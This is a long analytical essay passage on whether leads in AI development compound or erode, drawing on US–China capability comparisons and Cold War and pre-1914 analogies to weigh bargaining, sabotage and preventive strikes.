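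This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If the return is 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If it is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 19%. On these figures, AI progress probably does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but the plausible range includes values at which it would. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each extra point to be growing. In a less formal note from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, two of them write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (*Economics of recursive self improvement*, 2026).

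Others doubt that existing data can support such estimates. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence and argue that empirical work on the question has so far used flawed data and models. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a forecast by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, similarly complained that it did not stress enough how crude its estimates were.

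### Bottlenecks and ceilings

Even if an acceleration begins, it may not last. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Even making that step free would only halve the total cost, so efficiency could at most double. Some methods also have natural limits. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot may soon clear the low branches but be of little use higher up.

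Computing power is the most discussed bottleneck. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and by one estimate only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models. Nobody has established how much extra AI labour could make up for a shortage of computing power to run experiments. Some algorithms also become useful only at a very large scale, so a developer that discovered them would still have to wait for enough chips.

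A leader with few chips can keep pulling ahead if progress depends mainly on better ideas, but if it depends on computing power, the side with more chips has the advantage, even if it is behind. Kokotajlo considered an example in which Israel was six months ahead of the United States but had only 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He dropped the example because he thought the United States would catch up quickly. A leader can also buy more chips with the money that better AI brings in from customers and investors, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to be slower than the one in which better AI speeds up AI research.

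An acceleration may also be limited to some fields. AI systems improve most easily at tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as programming and mathematics. A leader could then move far ahead in those fields while its lead in messier work grew little.

A laggard could also gain on a leader with better models by putting its own new models to work in research more quickly. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), an improvement speeds up research only after a delay, while the developer builds, tests and deploys a successor system, and part of the possible gain is lost in the process.

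### Which side will try harder?

All of these calculations hold each side's effort fixed, whereas economists who study patent races ask which competitor will invest more. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993), Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled two firms that each spend money to move the gap between them in their own favour, with chance also playing a part. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profit, though other effects can offset this.

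Suppose two firms each earn 3 when they are level, but if one comes to dominate, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. A firm that is slightly ahead gains 7 by ending up dominant instead of level, while its rival gains only 3 by ending up level instead of dominated. The leader therefore invests more, and its lead tends to grow. This happens because the firms' combined profit is higher when one dominates (10) than when they are level (6). If dominance were worth only 5, the leader would have 2 at stake and the laggard still 3, so the laggard would invest more and the gap would tend to close.

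Competition between AI companies may resemble the first case, if the best system can charge far more than its nearest rival. Competition between states may differ, because a state dominated by another can lose more than the other gains. Suppose equality is again worth 3 to each, but domination is worth 8 to the stronger state and −5 to the weaker one. Compared with equality, the leader then stands to gain 5 from domination, and the laggard stands to lose 8. Fear of domination would drive the laggard to spend more. This would help erode the lead, provided the laggard could buy enough chips.

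## Have leads in AI been growing or shrinking so far?

Leads in AI have not clearly grown or shrunk since 2025. Most estimates from that period put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones, but they conflict on whether that gap is growing or shrinking. American companies have overtaken each other every few weeks or months. AI systems now do part of the research at leading companies, but the available measurements do not show that this has widened anyone's lead.

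### Open-weight and closed models

Much of the evidence compares *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with *closed* models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is also a rough comparison of the two countries.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses its Capabilities Index to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best models overall. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. From January to late May 2026, that date was four months earlier on average. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

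This is weak evidence of a growing lead. In index points, the capability gap rose only from about 7 to 8, and the margin of error on the newer figure runs from 7 to 11.

The four-month figure also relies on a lenient standard for when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these runs. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

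The gap also depends on the day it is measured. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it was about 6 points behind OpenAI's best released model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 8 points.

Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares the two kinds of test and finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests often run open-weight models through outside providers, and a badly configured copy could make a model look worse than it is.

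### How much the lag depends on the test

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matches it to older American models in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), as does the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A third comparison, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines many tests.

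| Test of GLM-5.2 | American model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding tests | Slightly above Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | At most 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| All subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
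| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 |

The lag for GLM-5.2 alone ranges from two months to almost seven, depending on the test. Z.ai's figure is the least reliable. On a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, an older model than the one Z.ai compared it to.

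Results depend heavily on the choice of test, so only repeated use of the same tests can show a trend. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its July 2026 range was 4 to 7 months, which suggests that the lead shrank. AISI warns that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

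CAISI's estimates of the lag also fell. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. In July, it put GLM-5.2 six months behind. But between the two assessments, CAISI replaced a test of abstract reasoning with a test of hacking skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% on the abstract reasoning test, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5, so the change may partly explain the shorter lag.

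### Has China caught up?

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some observers concluded that the American lead was over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten two of the newest American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of front-end coding. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month American lead no longer held.

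A week after the release, however, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed that Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in this field. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models 28.5. The institutes also asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models became able to run any code they liked in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, so Chinese models were improving quickly.

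Bloomberg Intelligence put China's AI gap with the US at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

Such percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Mythos Preview 95% on one set of school-level mathematics problems. On the test of browser exploits, they scored 21% and 57%. If most of the tests in an average are easy, the gap will look small even when the models differ clearly on the hardest tasks.

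CAISI's estimates of overall ability partly avoid this problem by taking the difficulty of each task into account. In its method, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI fits both quantities to the test results and converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

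The most recent figures conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from the autumn of 2026, suggests that China's lag of three to six months could grow to nine, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and American companies were making their models harder to copy. The best American model then scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47, compared with 60 and 51 in June. The gap had doubled from 9 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones.

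Results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggest a fairly stable lag. In October 2026, Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber abilities. In September, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Both figures are close to the average lag for Chinese models since 2023, though they come from different tests.

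Zilan Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations kept placing Chinese models months behind while American commentators kept describing China as catching up. She attributes this partly to anxiety about losing the race, which makes people overweight selective evidence. Such impressions can matter as much as the measurements, because a government decides whether to act early based on the shift it expects.

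### How long does a company stay in first place?

Leads among companies have been much less stable than leads among countries. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top position changed 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

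If being ahead already sped up a company's research a great deal, the leading company should have held first place for longer. The turnover is therefore evidence against leads between companies compounding strongly. But it may partly reflect more frequent releases, and a company that replaces its own best model ends that model's time in first place without losing the lead.

Up to the end of 2025, every model that topped Epoch's index came from the United States. American companies can overtake each other every few weeks while the country stays half a year ahead, so this turnover does not show that the American lead is fragile.

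### How much of the laggard's progress depends on the leader?

Copying may have kept China's lag stable so far by offsetting a strong tendency for America's lead to grow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American laboratories closely. Chinese companies can adopt methods that others have proven, buy the same specialised training data at lower prices, and learn from blog posts, conversations and espionage. They can also use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of another.

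If that estimate is right, following the leader roughly halves the lag. But nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without a leader to follow, so the figure is much less certain than a comparison of two existing models.

The direct evidence of distillation is contested. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, while several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but badly at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a rival that trained on its models' answers would get few examples of hacking.

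The explanation is plausible for Kimi K3 but does not fit all Chinese models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall, while distillation from a restricted model should produce the opposite pattern. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into Kimi K3's cyber skills.

Matching an older model's performance also costs much less than it did when that model was new. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

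These figures cover the cost of using a model, not of developing it. They show that any particular ability spreads quickly, which erodes an advantage based on that ability alone. A leader can still keep its overall lead if it develops new abilities as fast as the old ones spread.

### Computing power and automated research

The strongest evidence that leads could compound is the concentration of resources. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Trump White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could repeat the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest.

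So far, this advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only about six months. One reason may be that each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step takes four times as much, a sixteenfold advantage amounts to only two steps. Chinese companies have also needed less computing power to reach a level others had already reached. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it on Epoch's index.

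A large advantage in computing power could matter more once AI systems do most of the research, because the leader could run many more of them than its rivals. At Anthropic, the share of research done by AI systems had reached 26% by August 2026. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on how well those models judge work done by systems like themselves.

A rise in that share may not bring an equal rise in speed, because the remaining steps can become bottlenecks. In a September 2026 system card, which describes the tests of a new model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the acceleration probably does not yet sustain itself.

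Even a clear acceleration at Anthropic would not show that its lead was growing. The lead would grow only if AI sped up Anthropic's research more than its rivals', and they can use AI too. Chinese companies can use open-weight models that are only months behind, and perhaps American models as well. The leader's advantage comes from the models it keeps for itself. There is also no similar index for Chinese laboratories to compare with Anthropic's.

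### What comparisons of released models leave out

The measured lags are between models that developers have released or given to outside testers. A developer may have a better model that only its own staff can use, and the measured lag can change simply because a developer changes how long it waits before a release.

Suppose the laggard is really eight months behind and releases its models immediately, while the leader waits one month to release its own. The measured lag is seven months. If the leader starts waiting four months, the measured lag falls to four, although the laggard has not caught up. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve the true gap or even widen it, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from.

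The number of months between AI systems is also a poor measure of their relative power. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A model six or seven months behind can therefore already be a dangerous weapon. In other tasks, a few months might determine whether an AI system can do the work at all.

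A state's lead also depends on how well its economy and armed forces use AI. Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026) divides the competition into five races: developing advanced AI, using it in the economy, gaining military power from it, dominating the global market and managing large-scale risks. Jackson argues that a country that develops or adopts advanced AI later could overtake an early leader if it suffers less damage from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

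For example, suppose the leader gains 10 a year from AI but loses 4 to such damage, while the laggard starts a year later, gains 9 a year and loses 1. The leader is ahead for the first three years, both have 24 after the fourth, and the laggard is ahead from then on. Jackson's argument rests on hypothetical scenarios and comparisons with earlier disasters, so it shows that overtaking is possible but not how likely it is. The argument is also weaker if the leader can use its early advantage to stop the laggard from catching up.

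A longer record of the same measurements would still leave the main question open, because people have directed most AI research throughout the period the data cover. The capability gap can also widen while the time lag stays constant, so a six-month lag in both 2025 and 2026 cannot show whether the lead would start to compound once AI systems did nearly all of the research.

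## If the lead is eroding, what do the leader and the laggard each want?

If a lead is eroding, the leader's bargaining position is strongest today, while the laggard gains by waiting. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.7 now and 0.5 in five years, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. Today the laggard would accept any share of the prize above 0.2, and the leader would concede up to 0.4. In five years the leader will concede up to 0.6, and the laggard will insist on at least 0.4, the most it could get today.

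The laggard can therefore promise almost anything today, as long as it stays free to keep growing. So the leader has more reason to care about the laggard's growth than about the share the laggard promises to accept. The leader will want limits on factories, materials or computer chips, which take time to rebuild, and inspectors who would notice a breach early. These are the terms the laggard has most reason to refuse, because they would make its present weakness permanent.

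A leader that cannot get such terms can try to slow the laggard down, by means ranging from refusing to sell it technology to launching a preventive attack. How urgent this seems depends on how long the leader expects to stay ahead.

### How long would the atomic monopoly last?

The United States held an eroding lead between July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, told the secretary of war that any nation with good scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years.

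In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. It repeated these dates on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before President Truman announced it. This overestimate of the time left may have made the United States less likely to attack, since a government that expects four more years of monopoly can put off the decision.

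### Who should disarm first?

The United States tried to get binding terms while it was still the only country with the bomb. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread the plants across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would notice and have plants of their own.

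This plan would have taken away the means of building a bomb, which is what a declining side should want. It did not rely on a Soviet promise of good behaviour.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape them. The order of steps favoured the United States. The system of control and punishment had to be working before the Americans would stop making bombs, dispose of those they had and give the authority everything they knew about producing atomic energy.

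Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would have six months to pass their own laws against violations, and a committee would work out international controls. Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have destroyed its bombs in return for a Soviet promise not to build any, before inspectors could check whether the Soviet Union was keeping that promise.

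The Americans had good reason to doubt that promise. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

But the Soviet side also had reason to doubt the American promise to disarm last. If the Soviet Union was three years from a bomb and stopped work during a two-year first stage, the United States could then refuse to disarm. Its monopoly would last five years instead of three, and it would also have learned where the Soviet mines and plants were. Even if the United States destroyed its bombs, its scientists would still know how to make them.

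American statements did little to remove this doubt. Acheson's committee assured American readers that if the plan broke down partway, the United States would still be in a favourable position on atomic weapons. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. That same month the American navy tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

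In the simple model, only the rising side's promise is in doubt, because the declining side will later have less power to break its own. But if the two sides disarm in stages, both promises can fail, even when the lead is eroding. An agreement that stops the laggard's growth also stops the leader's decline, and until the leader disarms, it has both the power and the incentive to keep what it has.

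A different order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered, and Soviet officials also objected to foreign control over their industry. The negotiations show why each side distrusted the other's timetable, but they don't show that this distrust alone prevented a deal.

### Why didn't the United States attack?

Some Americans wanted to stop the Soviet Union by force. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any country it did not fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested several times in the late 1940s that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. His proposal combined the leader's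 two aims, since it would have used the threat of attack to get binding terms.

One reason the government did not follow this advice is that the monopoly was worth less in a war than it seemed. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. Few of its aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% and kill 2.7 million people, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder its army's advance into Western Europe.

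The United States might have won a long war, but its allies could have been overrun in the meantime. Under the simplified condition for war, the prospect of heavy losses from fighting can keep even a likely winner from attacking.

Preventive war also faced moral and political objections. NSC 68, a review of American strategy from April 1950, warned that an unprovoked attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and repeated the military judgment that atomic bombing alone would not force a surrender. That August, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. A few days later, Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

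The argument for preventive war continued after the American nuclear monopoly ended. The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) that preventive war had much more support inside the American government between 1949 and 1954 than people had assumed. A few Soviet bombs did not threaten American cities, but a large stockpile would, so the most dangerous part of the shift was still to come.

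Trachtenberg also found that American policy became bolder as American forces grew. In 1950 officials thought the country was too weak to risk a major war and wanted to rearm first. By 1953 they were more willing to escalate the war in Korea. For a few years, the United States was gaining strength but expected to lose its advantage later. A side in that position does best to wait until its strength peaks, so it may be most tempted to attack some years after it first notices the threat.

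President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterrence might drive the United States to war, but he also asked what the victors would do with a ruined area stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. They would have had to control that territory indefinitely to prevent another Soviet bomb. By early 1955 his administration had formally rejected preventive war.

*Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Stimson Center, 2026) argues more broadly that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war thought that escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at every level of fighting, was achievable or safe. The paper uses this history to criticise current American nuclear policy, but its claim fits the decisions of Truman and Eisenhower, who both turned down a preventive war that in theory offered their country its best odds.

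### Germany and Russia before 1914

German leaders before the First World War also expected to lose their advantage, and they risked war. As Fearon points out, Russia could not credibly promise restraint, so reassurance would have been of little use. The details of the Russian build-up explain why German leaders acted when they did.

In 1914 Russia adopted a programme that would enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would carry Russian troops to the German border faster. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia was fully mobilised, and then turn east. Faster Russian mobilisation would ruin this plan even if the German army got no weaker. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later wrote that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish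 arming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance.

Unlike American planners in 1949, the Germans had a plan that seemed to offer a quick victory, but only if they used it before a certain date. Historians disagree about how much fear of Russia drove the decision to go to war, since some German leaders also wanted to expand. Still, the comparison suggests that a declining leader is more dangerous when it believes it can win quickly than when it merely has a powerful weapon.

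### Should a leader in AI act before a rival catches up?

The fear of losing a lead has influenced American AI policy for several years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that spread among American officials after the release of ChatGPT: that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks, was imminent; that it would arrive suddenly; and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas led to a strategy of doing everything possible to stop China from building AGI first.

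In this argument, the American lead erodes until someone builds AGI, and then the winner's lead compounds. If that is right, falling behind by a few months at the wrong time could be as bad as falling behind for good. If the winner's lead did not compound, the leader would risk only being level or behind for a while, which is a much weaker reason to act now.

Others stress what a rival would do with the lead. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could let an authoritarian government repress people without needing human enforcers, and calls Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it also has a commercial interest in this view. If Anthropic is right, the leader has more to lose by falling behind, but that does not show that an attack would prevent the loss.

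In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advises keeping American technology from helping Chinese AI, and preparing to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first.

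*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes calls the United States the "laggard state" in a scenario where China is ahead. Since the United States is ahead today, his scenario is about a leader that expects to be overtaken. The United States could intervene by sending people to sabotage the Chinese systems or by attacking them through computer networks, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It could also use missiles and bombs, which he describes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to cause escalation.

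Stokes proposed preparing for a decision about strikes, not carrying them out now, despite the title of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. TechRadar rightly asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI. Stokes worries about a surprise Chinese breakthrough, which would leave little time for verification. CNAS also acknowledges that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. The United States would then have to attack on a guess or wait until attacking might no longer help.

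Stokes thinks that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. He also thinks that AGI is not the central goal of China's AI community, and may never be. An attack could therefore start a war over a shift in power that was not going to happen.

The proposal also affects how China interprets American promises. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run Global Times, calls the idea indistinguishable from terrorism and presents it as the next step after restrictions on technology. The editorial exaggerates how close Stokes's views are to official policy. But if the Chinese government takes such proposals seriously, it has a reason to hide its progress, which would make a surprise more likely. As with the Baruch Plan, it would also have a reason to refuse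 inspections that reveal where its most important facilities are.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, notes that the first state to develop AGI might launch a preventive attack to preserve its advantage (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). It would be in the position of the United States in 1946, with a monopoly that it expected to lose.

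The leader might also struggle, as the United States did, to turn a monopoly into usable military strength. Mueller expects a country to need more than a few years to integrate AGI into its economy and armed forces. If the laggard is only six or seven months behind, it could have AGI long before the leader has finished. The leader would then have a motive to attack well before AGI had improved its odds of winning. If integration were much faster or the lag much longer, the monopoly would be more useful and the leader more tempted to attack.

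China today also has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1946. Mueller thinks they do much to discourage a large strike on China's AI industry, but much less to discourage a small or deniable one. A state that expects to stay hidden does not fear retaliation, and if an attack has almost no downside, it may seem worth trying even when it will probably fail. A leader in AI is therefore more likely to choose covert sabotage than bombing.

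Sabotage gives the leader only limited time, however. Suppose the laggard is six months behind and closes one month of the gap every three months, so it will catch up in 18 months. An attack that sets it back two months delays that date by six months. The leader then faces the same choice, but the laggard is now better defended and has less reason to trust any agreement.

### Whose promises do people doubt now?

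American doubts about an agreement on AI focus mostly on China's promises, as the theory predicts for an eroding lead. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) questions whether China complies with its treaties, and complains that China benefits from other countries' enforcement of them while protecting its own markets. NIPP's argument is about China's past conduct, but the commitment problem would remain even if that conduct had been perfect.

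CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but that China is open to dialogue because some of the risks cross borders. A laggard playing for time would say the same as one that sincerely wanted an agreement. A better test is whether it would accept limits on its own growth, such as a verified cap on computing power. Even a sincere laggard might refuse, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, if the leader kept its advantage until the last step.

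### Why a laggard that is catching up should wait

In the bargaining models, a rising side gains by waiting, so a laggard that expects to catch up has little reason to attack. In the opening example, a war now would give the laggard 0.2 a year, while peace gives it at least that much immediately and at least 0.4 a year once it has caught up. So however impatient the laggard is, attacking is worse than waiting, unless it expects the leader to attack first or to stop its rise in some other way.

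Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower". It would let American companies do the expensive pioneering work and accept that they would reach AGI first, because it expected to make better practical use of the technology. Spying on American laboratories would then be a priority, but attacking them would be counterproductive, since it would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

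Some observers think China has already made this choice. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the most capable AI will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting on wide adoption and on building AI into physical systems. But Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many people are sure China wants to beat the United States to the most advanced AI, while others think it prefers to use existing systems and reproduce American breakthroughs. It also describes a dispute over whether catching up will stay quick or become slower and more expensive.

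That second dispute matters more for the risk of war. A fast follower has reason to be patient only while it can keep copying the leader. If the leader stopped publishing and selling its best systems, or AI research became too fast to copy, the laggard could quickly go from expecting equality to expecting permanent inferiority. A leader's efforts to protect an eroding lead could therefore remove its rival's main reason not to attack.

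*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game theory paper by a RAND author, reaches a less hopeful result. It starts with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the model predicts that they will sabotage each other. A single round has no later period in which the laggard could catch up, and the chance to catch up is a fast follower's main reason to wait. The single-round model therefore describes a laggard with no hope of catching up better than one that is closing the gap.

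Being able to follow also weakens the case for an American strike. If China reached AGI first, the United States could try to copy it, as Stokes himself recommends preparing to do. The easier it is for a laggard to catch up, the faster an American lead erodes, but the sooner the United States could recover if overtaken. A strike makes most sense if China could catch up easily before AGI and the United States could not catch up easily afterwards. Anyone who argues for a strike needs to explain why copying would stop working once China reached AGI.

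## If the lead is compounding, what do the laggard and the leader each want?

If a lead is compounding, the leader gains by waiting, while the laggard's bargaining position is strongest today. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.7 now and 0.9 in five years, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. Today the laggard will insist on at least 0.2 of the prize, and the leader would concede up to 0.4. In five years the laggard would expect to gain nothing from a war, and the leader would concede at most 0.2, which is the minimum the laggard would accept today.

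The laggard's distrust of the leader's later promises can prevent a deal that would leave the leader better off than war. In the simplified model used earlier, a laggard with a 0.3 chance of winning could get 2 in total by fighting now. If war is about to become worthless to it, the most it can count on from peace is this year's whole prize, worth 1. A reliable 0.11 in every later year would make up the difference, and the leader would still get 8, compared with 6 from a war. The laggard fights because it does not believe the leader will keep giving it that share.

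A laggard facing a compounding lead can settle on terms that do not depend on the leader's goodwill, race to catch up, steal the leader's technology, sabotage it, or submit. Every option except submission gets harder as the gap grows.

### Minorities and rebels facing a stronger state

In the 1990s, well before anyone applied the idea to AI, the political scientist Fearon used this kind of shift to explain ethnic wars. When a country breaks up, a minority may end up in a new state whose majority has not yet built an army and police. The majority can offer the minority generous rights, but it could withdraw them once the state is stronger. The minority may therefore fight for independence early, even though it is already the weaker side. The Serbs of Croatia faced this choice in 1991.

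Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, studied 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Some of the longest were fights over land between a local ethnic minority and state-supported settlers from the country's dominant group. He estimated that such wars had a median length of about 24 years, compared with about eight for wars with none of the features he linked to unusually long or short conflicts. He argues that both sides know the settlers' supporters will press the government to break any promise of regional self-rule, so the rebels have little reason to accept one.

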